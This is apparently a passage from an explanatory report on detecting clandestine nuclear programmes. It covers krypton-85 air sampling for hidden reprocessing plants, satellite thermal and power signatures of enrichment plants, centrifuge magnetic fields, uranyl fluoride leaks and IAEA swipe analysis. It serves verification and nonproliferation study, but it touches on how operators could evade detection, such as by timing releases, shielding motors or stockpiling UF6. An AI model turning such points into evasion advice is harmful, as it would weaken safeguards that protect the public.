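La Hague is the largest source of variation in krypton-85 levels. In Schoeppner's model it releases about 226,000 TBq a year, or 620 TBq a day. One day's release is nearly as much as a hidden plant would emit while separating 40 kg of weapons plutonium. He considered a search of Europe "virtually impossible" while both La Hague and Sellafield were running.

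### From a release to an expected reading

To plan a search, analysts need to know how large an area would have detectable krypton-85 from a hidden plant. They calculate this with atmospheric transport models, which come in two main types. A grid model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates, step by step, how much gas moves from each box to its neighbours. It can simulate the whole planet's atmosphere for decades, but it spreads the gas from a single stack through an entire box at once. A particle model releases many imaginary particles, each carrying a share of the krypton, and moves them with the recorded winds plus some random turbulence. The number of particles in a place gives the concentration there. This type of model represents the gas from a single stack well, but it becomes slow as the particles accumulate.

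Roß used both a grid model and a particle model. The grid model reconstructed the krypton-85 background from 1971 to 2006 using the known plants' yearly releases, and its results matched German measurements very well except close to the sources. The particle model followed plumes from hypothetical plants. With six-hour releases of 3.2 TBq, the amount released in separating about 200 g of plutonium, an inspector who could sample near the middle of the plume would usually detect it within 24 hours. After that, the chance of detection fell quickly.

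Schoeppner placed imaginary plants at 16 sites across the Middle East and released krypton from each on every day of 2010. He followed each plume for ten days and measured the area where it exceeded the threshold, which he calls the footprint. The averages below come from his earlier calculations with Glaser and cover both steady releases and releases on one day a week.

| Plutonium separated | Time to reach 8 kg | Footprint with today's background | Footprint 30 years after all declared releases end |
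|---|---|---|---|
| 22 g a day | 1 year | 850–1,800 km² | 18,000–19,000 km² |
| 270 g a day | 1 month | 23,000–25,000 km² | 260,000–275,000 km² |
| 1,100 g a day | 1 week | 120,000–125,000 km² | 970,000–1,200,000 km² |

A rough hand calculation gives a similar size. A plant separating 270 g a day releases about 4.3 TBq a day. If one day's release spreads evenly through a layer 1 km deep until its concentration falls to a threshold of 0.13 Bq per cubic metre, it covers about 33,000 km². Real plumes are uneven, and some of their krypton is in thin edges below the threshold.

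Operators publish few details of when they release krypton, so Schoeppner assumed that declared plants release it evenly through the year. They actually release it in bursts, which probably makes the background vary more than in his model and the true footprints somewhat smaller.

### How many samples a search needs

Suppose aircraft take *n* air samples a day at random points in a region of area *A*, and a hidden plant has a footprint of area *a*. Each sample misses the footprint with probability 1 − *a*/*A*. Over *d* days, all of them miss with that probability multiplied by itself *nd* times. To reach a detection probability *P*, the search therefore needs

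$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{d\,\ln(1-a/A)}$$

samples a day. Schoeppner sets *P* at 90% and *d* at the time the plant takes to separate 8 kg, so that the alarm comes before the first bomb's worth is complete.

A region of 10 million km² is about the size of China or the United States. The formula gives 33 samples a day for detecting a plant there that separates 8 kg of plutonium a month, if the plant's footprint is 23,000 km². Schoeppner's IPFM report gives about 50, which corresponds to a footprint of about 15,000 km². Footprints at his 16 sites ranged from half to twice their average, so the two sampling estimates are compatible, and 50 is the more cautious.

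A slower plant gives searchers more time, but they need more samples a day because its footprint shrinks by more than its output does. A plant that works twelve times more slowly has a footprint 27 times smaller if it releases its krypton steadily, because more of its thin plume stays below the threshold. For a plant that separates 8 kg a year, searchers need about 150 samples a day, and 50 a day would give only an even chance.

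Schoeppner compared two regions in the Middle East, one made up of all 24 countries that might join a zone free of nuclear weapons and one made up of the ten that have or had nuclear programmes or have announced plans for them.

| Samples a day for a 90% chance | All 24 countries (15.1 million km²) | Ten countries (9.8 million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant separating 8 kg a week or a month, today | up to 100 | about 50 |
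| Plant separating 8 kg a year, today | 85–310 | 50–150 |
| Any of these plants, 10 years after declared reprocessing ends | about 40 | about 20 |
| Any of these plants, 30 years after declared reprocessing ends | about 10 | about 5 |

Leaving out 14 countries cuts the area by a third but the number of samples by half, because many of those countries lie nearer the equator, where rising air lifts plumes away from the ground. The range for the slow plant depends on how it releases its gas, because a weekly burst stays detectable over a larger area than a steady release, which fades into the background.

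Fifty samples a day would be demanding but not unreasonable. In Schoeppner's plan, aircraft based at three airports would collect about 17 samples per airport, descending below 1 to 2 km for each one because fresh krypton usually thins out before it rises higher. A conventional counter handles two to six samples a day, so the laboratories would need between 9 and 25 counters. About four atom traps could do the same work, since each finishes a measurement in an hour and a half.

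A fixed network would cost more. The nuclear test-ban treaty needs only 40 stations worldwide to watch for radioactive xenon, which has little background, but krypton from a small plant disappears into the background within a few hundred kilometres. At a spacing of 300 km, covering 10 million km² would take about 110 stations. If each cost as much as a test-ban station, they would cost $110–220 million to build and $11–22 million a year to run. A plant's operator could also learn where the stations were and release gas when the wind forecast was favourable, which is much harder to do against sampling points chosen that morning.

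### Why the estimates sound so different

In *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (2016), Schoeppner and Glaser concluded that only plants separating at least 8 kg of plutonium a week have a chance of detection "with feasible outlay". Two years later, Schoeppner concluded in an IPFM report that about 50 samples a day could find a plant working at a quarter of that rate. Yet the later report uses footprints from the earlier calculations, so the physics did not change.

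The main change was the size of the territory. The 2016 paper considers sampling "over the world", and at 50 samples a day per 10 million km², covering all the land outside Antarctica would take nearly 700 a day. Searching is feasible for one region at a time but not for the whole planet. A small country needs even fewer samples, and Schoeppner estimates two or three a day for North Korea, collected by a single aircraft.

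The size of the plant matters as much. In his Middle East paper, Schoeppner describes 8 kg a month as "quite large" if a state sustains it, and cites an estimate that Pakistan produces less. A first secret programme would more likely resemble the slow plant in the table, which takes up to three times as many samples to detect. Or it might store its spent fuel and reprocess it all within a few weeks, which would leave a large krypton-85 footprint but little time to react.

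Neither estimate allows for false alarms, so even the pessimistic one looks too optimistic. With 50 samples a day and an alarm at two standard deviations, ordinary air would set off about 34 false alarms a month. A plant that the search has a 90% chance of finding would add an average of 2.3 a month. Even if the plant exists, only about one alarm in sixteen would come from it.

Schoeppner suggests taking a second sample at the same spot the next day, then following up with satellite images, helicopters or inspections. The second sample would clear up most measurement errors, but by then the wind may have moved a real plume elsewhere.

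Raising the alarm threshold to 3.4 standard deviations, the level Kemp and Schlosser recommended for Tsukuba, would help more. It would shrink the footprint as much as cutting the plant's releases by 40%, which is nearly half, judging by the footprints above. The search would then need roughly 100 samples a day instead of 50, but would produce only one or two false alarms a month if the background has no long upper tail. Fifty samples a day is therefore better seen as enough to provide leads for further investigation than as enough to confirm a plant.

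Other information can make the search much cheaper. Excluding half the region because it has no roads or power supply halves the number of samples needed. Roß describes setting up a temporary network of two to ten stations in a single country under suspicion. He also describes how inspectors could forecast where the plume from a suspect area will go and sample it there, across the border if necessary. Finally, he suggests that inspectors take air samples on their routine visits, which would cost little but would cover few places at long intervals.

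### Ending civilian reprocessing

Krypton-85 from La Hague and other civilian plants masks small releases more than anything else does, and Schoeppner argues in the IPFM report that governments should stop reprocessing for any purpose. He proposes doing this through a treaty ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which governments have failed to negotiate since 1995. If the treaty also banned civilian reprocessing, the plumes from declared plants would vanish within days, and the number of samples needed would fall by about 20% on average. The krypton-85 baseline would then decay, so searchers would need 60% fewer samples than today after ten years and 90% fewer after thirty. Any fresh plume would also be suspect, because no declared plant could have produced it.

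The calculation is sound, but several things weaken it as a reason for a ban:

- The largest gains arrive decades after governments have given up their plants. The immediate gain is greatest near Europe and negligible in the Southern Hemisphere.
- It only helps if someone takes the samples, and nobody now runs a search of this kind.
- Governments that reprocess may insist that a treaty leave civilian plants alone. Schoeppner answers that civilian reprocessing is uneconomic and unnecessary, but that is an argument about energy policy, and it has to succeed on its own terms.

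If La Hague published detailed release data, analysts could predict its plumes and subtract them, but Schoeppner expects this to save only about 10% of the samples in regions with a strong background. Capturing the krypton at declared plants would clear the air as effectively as a ban, but it would also make krypton capture a proven industrial technology that a hidden plant could adopt.

### Closures and start-ups

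Sellafield provides a partial test. Its THORP plant stopped in 2018 and its Magnox plant in July 2022, after which krypton-85 releases fell significantly, according to the site's *Annual Review of Environmental Performance*. In Schoeppner's inventory, Sellafield accounted for about 45,000 of the 290,000 TBq released by all plants in a year. Without it, the worldwide baseline should eventually settle about 16% lower, with half of the drop taking about eleven years. European samplers benefited sooner, because Sellafield's peaks ended when its releases did.

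Starting up one large reprocessing plant could undo this. Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At the average release per tonne that Schoeppner's figures imply, it would add about 116,000 TBq of krypton-85 a year at full capacity, more than twice what Sellafield added. Most of the gas would blow out over the Pacific, so it would raise the world's baseline without adding many peaks over North Korea.

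Russia's pilot plant at Zheleznogorsk, which was starting up in 2018 with a planned capacity of 250 tonnes, would have the opposite effect because it is upwind of the Korean peninsula. Its plumes could obscure Yongbyon's even though its total releases would be modest. The plants that Schoeppner listed in China (50 tonnes a year) and India (350 tonnes in all) are small compared with La Hague (2,000 tonnes).

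Outside Europe and Japan, operators publish no release figures, so Roß had to estimate releases from the fuel each plant handled, with errors of 10 to 20% or more. Air samples are better evidence. The baseline in the German samples was still falling slightly in 2024, so releases from any plants that had started up by then had not outweighed the reduction from closures.

Germany's radiation office is using wind data to trace the krypton-85 in these samples to its sources, which also tests whether analysts can tell one plant from another. *Assessment of emissions from noble gas background sources* (Ross and Brander, 2025) applies this method to more than 10,000 of the samples. For 2006 to 2013, Brander, Ross and colleagues also have detailed release data from La Hague, so they can calculate how much of each reading that plant caused. Their work has not yet settled whether the remainder could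 reveal a new plant. If it could not, even in the best-sampled region in the world, a search with fewer samples and no release data would be unlikely to trace a plume to its source.

### Why no network operates

The IAEA has considered wide-area sampling since the early 1990s. A 1999 study for the agency compared krypton-85 with strontium, iodine and caesium isotopes. It found that air samples would usually be more likely than soil or water samples to reveal reprocessing. Two trials around reprocessing plants tested the logistics. The study judged a fixed worldwide grid of krypton stations too expensive. Researchers at a US national laboratory likewise warned of "exorbitant costs" in *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities in Environmental Monitoring*.

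In September 2005 the IAEA called a meeting of technical experts on noble gases. Roß quotes their advice that the agency "not pursue long range detection of noble gases", because the cost was high and a definitive detection was unlikely. The agency still accepted the first results of a German-funded modelling project, which included Roß's simulations, and a second phase was to estimate the cost of each sampling method.

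A distant krypton reading seldom identifies a building, so the experts' objection still holds for the task they had in mind. Random sampling from aircraft weakens their objection about cost, but it requires permission to fly low over the suspected country, and the IAEA's Board of Governors would first have to approve any wide-area sampling. The agency also has little money to develop the method. According to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020), it has no dedicated research budget and relies on support programmes in 21 member states.

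Nobody has much reason to build a sampling system without the Board's approval, but the Board has little to approve until an affordable system exists. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* (2024), from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes a way round this with a laboratory in a lorry trailer that collects and analyses samples as it travels. A lorry could not reach 50 random points a day across 10 million km², but it could record the normal background at chosen places before any suspicion arises. In a country that lets it in, it would also suit the small temporary network that Roß describes.

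## Electricity, heat and uranium leaks from centrifuge plants

Enriching uranium does not require dissolving spent fuel, so an enrichment plant releases no krypton-85 that air sampling could detect. It does give off heat from the electricity it uses, and it sometimes leaks a little uranium. Satellites could easily detect the heat of the large plants built in the Cold War. Modern plants use centrifuges, which need far less electricity and leak very little.

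### Diffusion plants seen from orbit

The older plants used gaseous diffusion, in which operators push UF6 gas through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster, so they pass through a little more often. *Uranium enrichment technologies* (Aalbergsjø, 2009), a survey for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives the gain per stage as a factor of only about 1.004, which means that weapons-grade uranium takes more than 3,500 stages. About half the gas crosses the barrier in each stage and comes out at lower pressure, so a compressor must recompress it before the next stage. Compression heats the gas, and cooling water must carry the heat away. The process uses about 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per SWU.

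The Portsmouth plant in Ohio typically drew about 1,000 MW, as much as a large nuclear reactor generates. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested whether the American satellite Landsat-5 could detect the plant's heat. Each pixel from its thermal sensor covered a square of ground 120 m across, and each of Portsmouth's three process buildings covered 11 to 13 hectares, or eight to nine pixels. Of about 200 archived images, 50 were clear enough to use. Bernstein analysed two of them, calculating each roof's temperature from its infrared radiation.

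| Process building | Roof above surroundings, 16 February 1991 | Roof above surroundings, 12 March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

The machinery caused only part of this warming. Bernstein calculated that if the ceiling inside was 60 °C, the roof would be about 14 °C warmer than the air on a day like the one in 1994, and that sunshine would add about 5 °C. In 1991 a breeze cooled the roofs. Even an idle building would look warm in a morning image, because a hollow building loses the sun's heat less well than the ground does. He had no image of the plant shut down for comparison. Still, he expected the machinery alone to warm the roofs by 5 to 6 °C in the hottest weather and usually by 10 °C or more, which the sensor could measure.

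Smaller changes were harder to detect. By 1994 the operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages in building 326, and its roof was 4 °C cooler than that of building 333, compared with 0.6 °C in 1991. A shutdown should cool the roof, but the supplier's image processing could account for about 2 °C of the difference, so Bernstein did not claim to have detected the shutdown. He recommended using thermal images to justify or prepare for inspections, but thought they were too easy to fool to rely on alone.

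Visible-light images can show more clearly whether a diffusion plant is running. Most diffusion plants outside Russia shed their heat through cooling towers, which release nearly saturated air that condenses into a white plume. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) also covers diffusion plants, and reports that Portsmouth's plumes were visible even in a Landsat image with 30 m pixels.

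Their other example was the Chinese plant at Lanzhou, whose main building was about 600 m long and 60 m wide. A Landsat-5 thermal image from February 1989 did not show the building. The plant may have been idle, or its roof may have been too narrow to warm a whole pixel noticeably. An image with 1 m pixels, taken by the commercial satellite IKONOS in February 2000, showed two rows of eight cooling towers without plumes, while plumes rose beside a nearby coal-fired power plant. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the enrichment plant was not running.

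Both studies were about confirming that known plants had shut down, as a treaty might require, and neither tried to find an unknown one. The method also no longer has diffusion plants to monitor. In 2008 Wood, Glaser and Kemp, in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, expected centrifuges to soon replace the last two, one in the United States and one in France, and both have since closed.

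### Why a centrifuge needs so little power

Centrifuges need less power mainly because they avoid the repeated compression. A single machine changes the ratio of the two isotopes by a factor of about 1.5, so the gas passes through far fewer stages. Boyer's teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2014), model a cascade of about thirty stages that enriches depleted uranium to 87%. The gas leaves each machine through small fixed tubes called scoops, which use the gas's own motion to push it onwards, so the stages don't need large compressors between them.

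Keeping the machine spinning also takes little energy. A kilogram of gas moving at 500 metres a second has 125 kilojoules of kinetic energy, or about 0.035 kWh. The rotor needs a burst of energy to reach full speed, but it turns in a vacuum, often with a magnetic bearing at the top and a needle at the bottom, so the motor then mainly replaces the energy lost to friction.

Published estimates of a centrifuge plant's power use relative to a diffusion plant's differ by a factor of five. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* says that a centrifuge plant might use as little as a tenth of the power. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, claims a twentieth (95% less), and Boyer gives a fiftieth. The dates of the estimates explain part of the spread. Aalbergsjø cites a claim of 100 to 300 kWh per SWU from 1983 and one of 50 kWh from 2008.

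The design of the machine explains much of the rest. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) assumes that the Pakistani P-2 centrifuge draws 200 watts and produces 5 SWU a year. That is 350 kWh per SWU, a seventh of the figure for diffusion. The European company Urenco's TC-12 machine is longer and faster and produces about 40 SWU a year. If a plant full of them uses 50 kWh per SWU, each machine's share of the power is about 230 watts, only slightly more than a P-2 draws. Output rises with the length of the rotor and the square of its speed, while the losses evidently rise much less.

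The best figure for a modern commercial plant is about 50 kWh per SWU, which is probably too low for a first secret plant. Aalbergsjø judged that the carbon-fibre rotors of the fastest machines were beyond the reach of the states of greatest concern at the time. The black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold older centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

### The load of a plant that makes one bomb's worth a year

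Producing the 5,000 SWU needed for one significant quantity by diffusion would take 5,000 × 2,400 = 12 million kWh, or an average of about 1.4 MW over a year. The table shows the same calculation for centrifuges. Its last column gives the floor area of offices that would use as much power, at the average of 70 watts per square metre that Zhang and von Hippel cite for American office buildings.

| Method | kWh per SWU | Average power | Offices with the same demand |
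|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 | 1,400 kW | 20,000 m² |
| P-2 centrifuges | 350 | 200 kW | 2,900 m² |
| Centrifuges at a tenth of diffusion | 240 | 140 kW | 2,000 m² |
| Centrifuges at a twentieth | 120 | 70 kW | 1,000 m² |
| Modern commercial centrifuges | 50 | 30 kW | 400 m² |

An electricity company would not notice any of the centrifuge loads. Even the diffusion load is modest. Portsmouth was conspicuous mainly because its capacity was 8.3 million SWU a year, about 1,700 times what one bomb a year requires. Commercial centrifuge plants are also large. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) gives 5.1 million SWU a year for the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, as reported in January 2025. A bomb programme needs about a thousandth of that, so a secret plant's small size hides it more than the efficiency of its machines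 does.

A hidden plant could be smaller still if its operators fed it low enriched uranium taken from a declared plant. Habib calculates that about 300 P-2 machines would then be enough, instead of 1,000. They would draw about 60 kW and need about 150 square metres.

The plutonium route gives off far more heat. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that a reactor making one significant quantity of plutonium a year has a thermal power of about 30 MW, 150 times the load of the P-2 plant. They add that many rivers could absorb even that much heat without warming enough for a satellite to detect.

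### Looking for the hall

Habib estimates that 1,000 P-2 machines would need a hall of about 500 square metres, and Aalbergsjø estimates about 600 for a plant that could supply one bomb a year. Both are smaller than many supermarkets. Zhang and von Hippel explain that such plants need no cooling towers, because operators usually cool them with chilled air and can release the heat through rooftop radiators. Satellite images with 1 m pixels show buildings of this size clearly, but a building's shape does not identify it as an enrichment plant. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same point about light industry in general.

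Thermal images from the satellites of 2000 would have contributed little. Zhang and von Hippel derive a simple condition for detection, which is that the area of the hot object multiplied by its excess temperature must exceed the area of one pixel multiplied by the smallest temperature difference the sensor can measure:

$$A\,(T - T_b) \ge A_p\,\Delta T_{th}$$

For a 500 m² hall, this gives the following minimum roof temperatures above the surroundings:

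| Satellite | Thermal pixel | Smallest measurable difference | Roof must be warmer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 | 120 m | 0.5–1 °C | 14–29 °C |
| Landsat-7 | 60 m | 0.5–1 °C | 4–7 °C |
| ASTER | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 3 °C |

Sunshine alone can warm a roof by more than the 3 to 7 °C that Landsat-7 and ASTER needed for detection, so a single slightly warm pixel would have shown only that a building was there. Zhang and von Hippel report that other analysts examined July 1992 Landsat-5 images of the larger centrifuge plants at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and Gronau, in Germany. They found no convincing sign of heat, even though the first Almelo plant filled about one pixel and had forty times the capacity of the small plant considered here.

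Sensors have improved unevenly since then. Landsat 9, launched in 2021, has thermal pixels of 100 m, coarser than Landsat 7's. In 2023 the British company SatVu launched a commercial satellite with thermal pixels of about 3.5 m, but it failed within months. At that resolution a 500 m² hall covers about 40 pixels, and Bernstein considered ten enough to detect an operating plant. American intelligence satellites may have had this ability much earlier. Zhang and von Hippel thought their thermal pixels could be as small as 2 m.

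With pixels this small, the difficulty is telling a centrifuge hall's heat from that of other buildings. The P-2 plant releases about 400 watts per square metre of floor. With the roof insulation that Bernstein assumed for Portsmouth, a hall would have to be 80 °C hotter than its roof to lose that much heat upwards, so its operators have to remove the heat with cooling equipment. If they hold the hall at 25 °C, Bernstein's heat-flow equation gives a roof about 5 °C warmer than the air on a 4 °C day. The roof of any workshop heated to the same temperature would be just as warm.

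The cooling units would stand out more. The hall would release 400 watts per square metre, nearly six times as much as an office, and analysts with sharp thermal images could list small buildings with surprisingly large cooling loads. The list would also include bakeries, laundries and server rooms. It would miss a plant with modern machines, because at 50 kWh per SWU the same hall would release less than 60 watts per square metre.

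A satellite may also miss a small centrifuge plant, because operators can start and stop it much faster than a diffusion plant, possibly between two passes. A diffusion plant must run steadily for at least two to three months before it delivers weapons-grade uranium, so a satellite that passes every few days or weeks will catch it running.

### Magnetic fields from the motors

Habib looked for a more distinctive electrical trace in the magnetic field of the centrifuge motors. Each motor runs on alternating current at a far higher frequency than the mains, about 4,000 cycles a second for a P-2 by Habib's estimate, and its coils produce a magnetic field that alternates at the same rate. Few other things nearby are likely to produce a field at exactly that frequency. Habib modelled each coil as a simple loop of current, whose field weakens with the cube of the distance, and checked the model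 on a computer's fan motor. The measured field weakened with distance to the power 2.9, close to the predicted 3.

The main natural interference at these frequencies is lightning, which sends radio pulses around the world. Using noise measurements from California and Colorado, and assuming that a filter removed the strongest pulses, Habib found that a magnetometer could detect 1,000 unshielded P-2 motors from 1 to 2.1 km away. A plant with ten times as many machines would be detectable from only 1.4 to 3.1 km away, because the fields of many motors partly cancel.

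Metal around the motors sharply reduces this range. For 1,000 machines, 10 mm of aluminium cuts Habib's figure to between 70 and 150 m, and 50 mm cuts it to less than 10 m. A 50 mm casing is realistic, since North Korea had ordered aluminium tubes 52 mm thick that a Western official considered suitable as centrifuge casings. Burying the plant would reduce the range less than such a casing, because a field at this frequency passes through tens of metres of wet soil before it weakens much.

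Even in the best case, one reading covers a circle with a radius of 2.1 km, or about 14 km², so checking the 10 million km² region used for the krypton estimates would take more than 700,000 readings. Habib concluded that long-range detection by this method was impossible. An instrument might still help to choose between a few suspected buildings if someone could bring it close enough.

Habib also tested whether the equipment that raises the frequency of the current leaves a trace on the power line. A small converter ran a motor at 400 cycles a second while an oscilloscope monitored the line about half a metre away. Noise on the line rose, in places to twice its normal level, but it spread over all frequencies, with no peak at 400 cycles a second that might have identified the source.

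### Where the uranium goes

Centrifuge plants keep most of their UF6 below atmospheric pressure, so when a pipe cracks, air leaks in and the gas mostly stays inside. Habib therefore expected air sampling to be much harder for these plants than for other nuclear facilities. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, wrote that there was no publicly known way to detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away. The Federation of American Scientists saw some hope of detecting plants through accidental UF6 leaks, but not enough to change its general view.

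Kemp suggested looking for secret conversion plants instead of centrifuge plants. Conversion plants turn mined uranium into UF6, the gas that centrifuge plants need, and handle it above atmospheric pressure, so it leaks outwards. If inspectors account for all the UF6 that states import or make in declared plants, a secret enrichment programme has to buy the gas on the black market or run a secret conversion plant. Finding such a plant would be strong evidence that a secret enrichment plant exists or is planned.

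Escaped UF6 does not remain a gas for long. It reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride (UO2F2), a solid, and hydrogen fluoride:

$$\mathrm{UF_6 + 2\,H_2O \rightarrow UO_2F_2 + 4\,HF}$$

If the leak is small, the uranyl fluoride forms particles well under a thousandth of a millimetre across. These settle so slowly that Kemp expects them to stay in the air for 4 to 40 days unless rain washes them out. No natural process makes uranyl fluoride, and Kemp found no common substance in the air that would break it down, though he wanted experiments to confirm this.

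An analyst has to identify the uranium compound, because neither the amount of uranium in the air nor its isotopes would reveal a conversion plant. Average rock contains 1.7 parts per million of uranium, so ordinary dust does too. A conversion plant does not enrich its uranium, so the isotopes have the same proportions as those in dust.

### How far the plume might reach

Kemp estimated the leakage from a conversion plant that supplies enough UF6 for one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. He assumed that the state has few centrifuges but plenty of uranium, so it uses 12.5 tonnes of natural uranium a year and leaves much of the uranium-235 in the tails. He took the leak rate from one American plant of the 1960s, which lost 0.24 grams of uranium per kilogram converted. Kemp puts the release at 3.8 kg of UF6 a year, or about 10 grams a day. His inputs give nearer 4.4 kg, but the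 difference is small beside the other uncertainties. The 5,000 SWU plant in the earlier example needs only about 6.9 tonnes of uranium, so the conversion plant supplying it would leak a little over half as much.

He then used recorded winds from January 2003 to simulate a continuous release over the plains of central Texas. At 200 to 400 km, the air typically held between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ micrograms of uranyl fluoride per cubic metre. City air contains about 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, so at the higher concentration uranyl fluoride would make up one part per billion of the collected dust. Kemp thinks many laboratory methods can reach that sensitivity, which would allow detection 200 to 300 km away. Beyond 400 km, a method would have to be ten times more sensitive.

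These distances depend on how much dust is in the air and on the weather. Rural air can hold only 4 micrograms per cubic metre, which would make the uranyl fluoride 25 times more concentrated in the sample, while desert air can hold more than 1,000, which would dilute it at least tenfold. Kemp published plots of plumes that reached farther than about 70% of those he simulated, so the distances would be shorter on an ordinary day.

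Accidents would release far more. Kemp modelled a spill of 200 kg of liquid UF6, half of which became airborne within ten minutes. Six days later, the modelled concentration at 400 to 800 km was still at least 10⁻³ micrograms per cubic metre, ten thousand times the highest value from routine leaks at 200 to 400 km. But searchers cannot count on an accident. At the American Sequoyah plant, about one cylinder in 11,600 lost all its contents while being filled, and a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year fills only about one cylinder a year. At that rate, a large spill would happen about once in 10,000 years. Kemp points out, though, that beginners make more mistakes and that most American plants have had a cylinder accident, and he concludes that nobody can estimate the probability from the records.

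### Whether conversion plants could be found this way

Kemp set three conditions for the method to work. The estimate of the leak, which came from one plant, must be realistic. Declared conversion plants in the region must not produce a background of uranyl fluoride. Someone must also develop a test sensitive enough for extremely dilute samples of mixed dust. Kemp suggested fluorescence, since some uranium fluorides glow strongly under ultraviolet or blue light, or a form of mass spectrometry that weighs molecules without breaking them. He could not name a method certain to work.

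If all three held, the search could take few air samples. Suppose a plant releases 9 grams of uranyl fluoride a day and the wind mixes it through a layer of air 1 km deep. One day's release could raise the air over 90,000 km² to a concentration of 10⁻⁷ micrograms per cubic metre. Real plumes are uneven and lose particles to the ground and the rain, so a tenth of that area is a safer guess. By the sampling formula used for krypton, about seven samples a day would then give a 90% chance of finding the plant within a year in a region of 10 million km². Finding a reprocessing plant that works equally slowly would take about 150 samples a day.

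The estimate depends most on the leak rate, and the 1960s plant is a weak guide to that because Kemp did not know whether it had air filters. In a well-designed plant, fans keep the building slightly below outside pressure and draw most of the contaminated air through filters. If these caught 99% of the release, the search would need at least 700 samples a day. Each sample would also take a lot of work to collect. At 10⁻⁷ micrograms per cubic metre, 10,000 cubic metres of air must pass through a filter to collect a billionth of a gram, whereas an atom trap can measure krypton-85 in a single litre of air. Aircraft could not easily take such large samples at random points, so searchers would need stations on the ground.

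There may also be no secret conversion plant to find. Boyer's slides list four ways Iran could have made highly enriched uranium, and only one involves making or buying UF6 in secret. The others use material from declared plants, including low enriched uranium and even depleted tails, so inspectors have to catch them by accounting for cylinders at those plants. A state that does build a secret conversion plant can make a year's supply of UF6 early, store it in one or two steel cylinders and close the plant before the centrifuges start.

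Kemp called his paper an initial analysis and wanted further research before anyone judged whether the method was feasible. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), a review of the field, reports that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system. It attributes this to cost, detector limits, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how strong the signals are. It concludes that verifying nuclear agreements in the long term will have to rely on methods other than environmental sensing.

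Uranyl fluoride is therefore the only trace considered here that could point to a possible plant from far away, and its use for this remains unproven. Electricity demand and heat are useful only after other information has narrowed the search to a few buildings. An analyst could then check whether a warehouse uses more power or needs more cooling than its stated purpose explains. Finding nothing unusual would not rule out a hidden plant, since a small one with efficient machines uses no more power than neighbouring offices.

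## Dust samples: how they are read and what they have revealed

Once a search has narrowed to a few buildings, IAEA inspectors can find out what people did inside by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths and sending the dust to laboratories that can measure the uranium in a single speck.

### From the cloth to the mass spectrometer

The cloth is 10 cm square and contains very little uranium of its own. A standard kit holds seven cloths in separate bags, clean-room gloves and a control swipe, which helps to show whether the inspectors brought in any of the dust. Cloths wiped over the same spot pick up nearly the same dust, so two laboratories can measure it independently, and the IAEA can test a stored cloth if a result looks odd.

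The agency also tried soil, water and plants, but came to prefer cloths. In the IAEA's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), David Donohue, then head of its clean laboratory at Seibersdorf near Vienna, explains that the other samples usually come from some distance from the facility, where the trace is heavily diluted, and that a kilogram of soil is awkward to carry.

At Seibersdorf, staff replace each sample's label with a code that hides the country and the site. They screen the sample with a gamma-ray detector without opening the bag, then use X-rays to look for uranium, which they can detect in amounts below a microgram. They use the results to decide how to handle the sample safely and which measurements to order. Analysts then send the duplicates to at least two laboratories, along with blank cloths and cloths carrying a known amount of material. The laboratories cannot tell these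 test cloths from real samples, so the IAEA can measure how often each one reports uranium on a blank cloth or misses it on a cloth that contains some.

Bulk analysis measures the whole cloth at once. Chemists burn it to ash, dissolve the ash and add a known quantity of a rare isotope such as uranium-233. They then purify the uranium and measure the ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-233 in a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. If they added 1 nanogram (a billionth of a gram) and find three atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-233, the cloth held about 3 nanograms of uranium-238. Losing some uranium during the chemistry does not affect the answer, because it removes both isotopes in the same proportion.

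Bulk analysis is very sensitive, but it gives only an average of the whole sample. Particle analysis measures specks individually, and laboratories do it in two main ways.

In the fission-track method, technicians put the dust in a research reactor next to a sheet of plastic. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic that show where the particles containing uranium-235 are. A technician lifts these particles out one by one and places each on a metal filament in a thermal ionisation mass spectrometer. The instrument heats the particle until it gives off ions, then sorts the ions by mass.

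Secondary ion mass spectrometry measures the enrichment of individual dust particles without a reactor. A vacuum device moves the dust from the cloth to a small plate, and a beam of ions scans the plate and knocks other ions loose. The instrument uses these to make separate images of uranium-235 and uranium-238. Each bright spot is a particle, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment. One automated run can cover several thousand particles.

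Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared the two methods in an interview with Chasse (2025), in *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*. The fission-track method is highly accurate, but a laboratory may analyse only a fraction of the thousands of particles on a cloth. The ion beam covers many more particles, but the plate also holds all the ordinary dust, and some molecules weigh nearly the same as a uranium isotope. For example, a uranium-235 atom joined to a hydrogen atom can be mistaken for uranium-236.

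### What the ratios show

| Measurement | What it shows |
|---|---|
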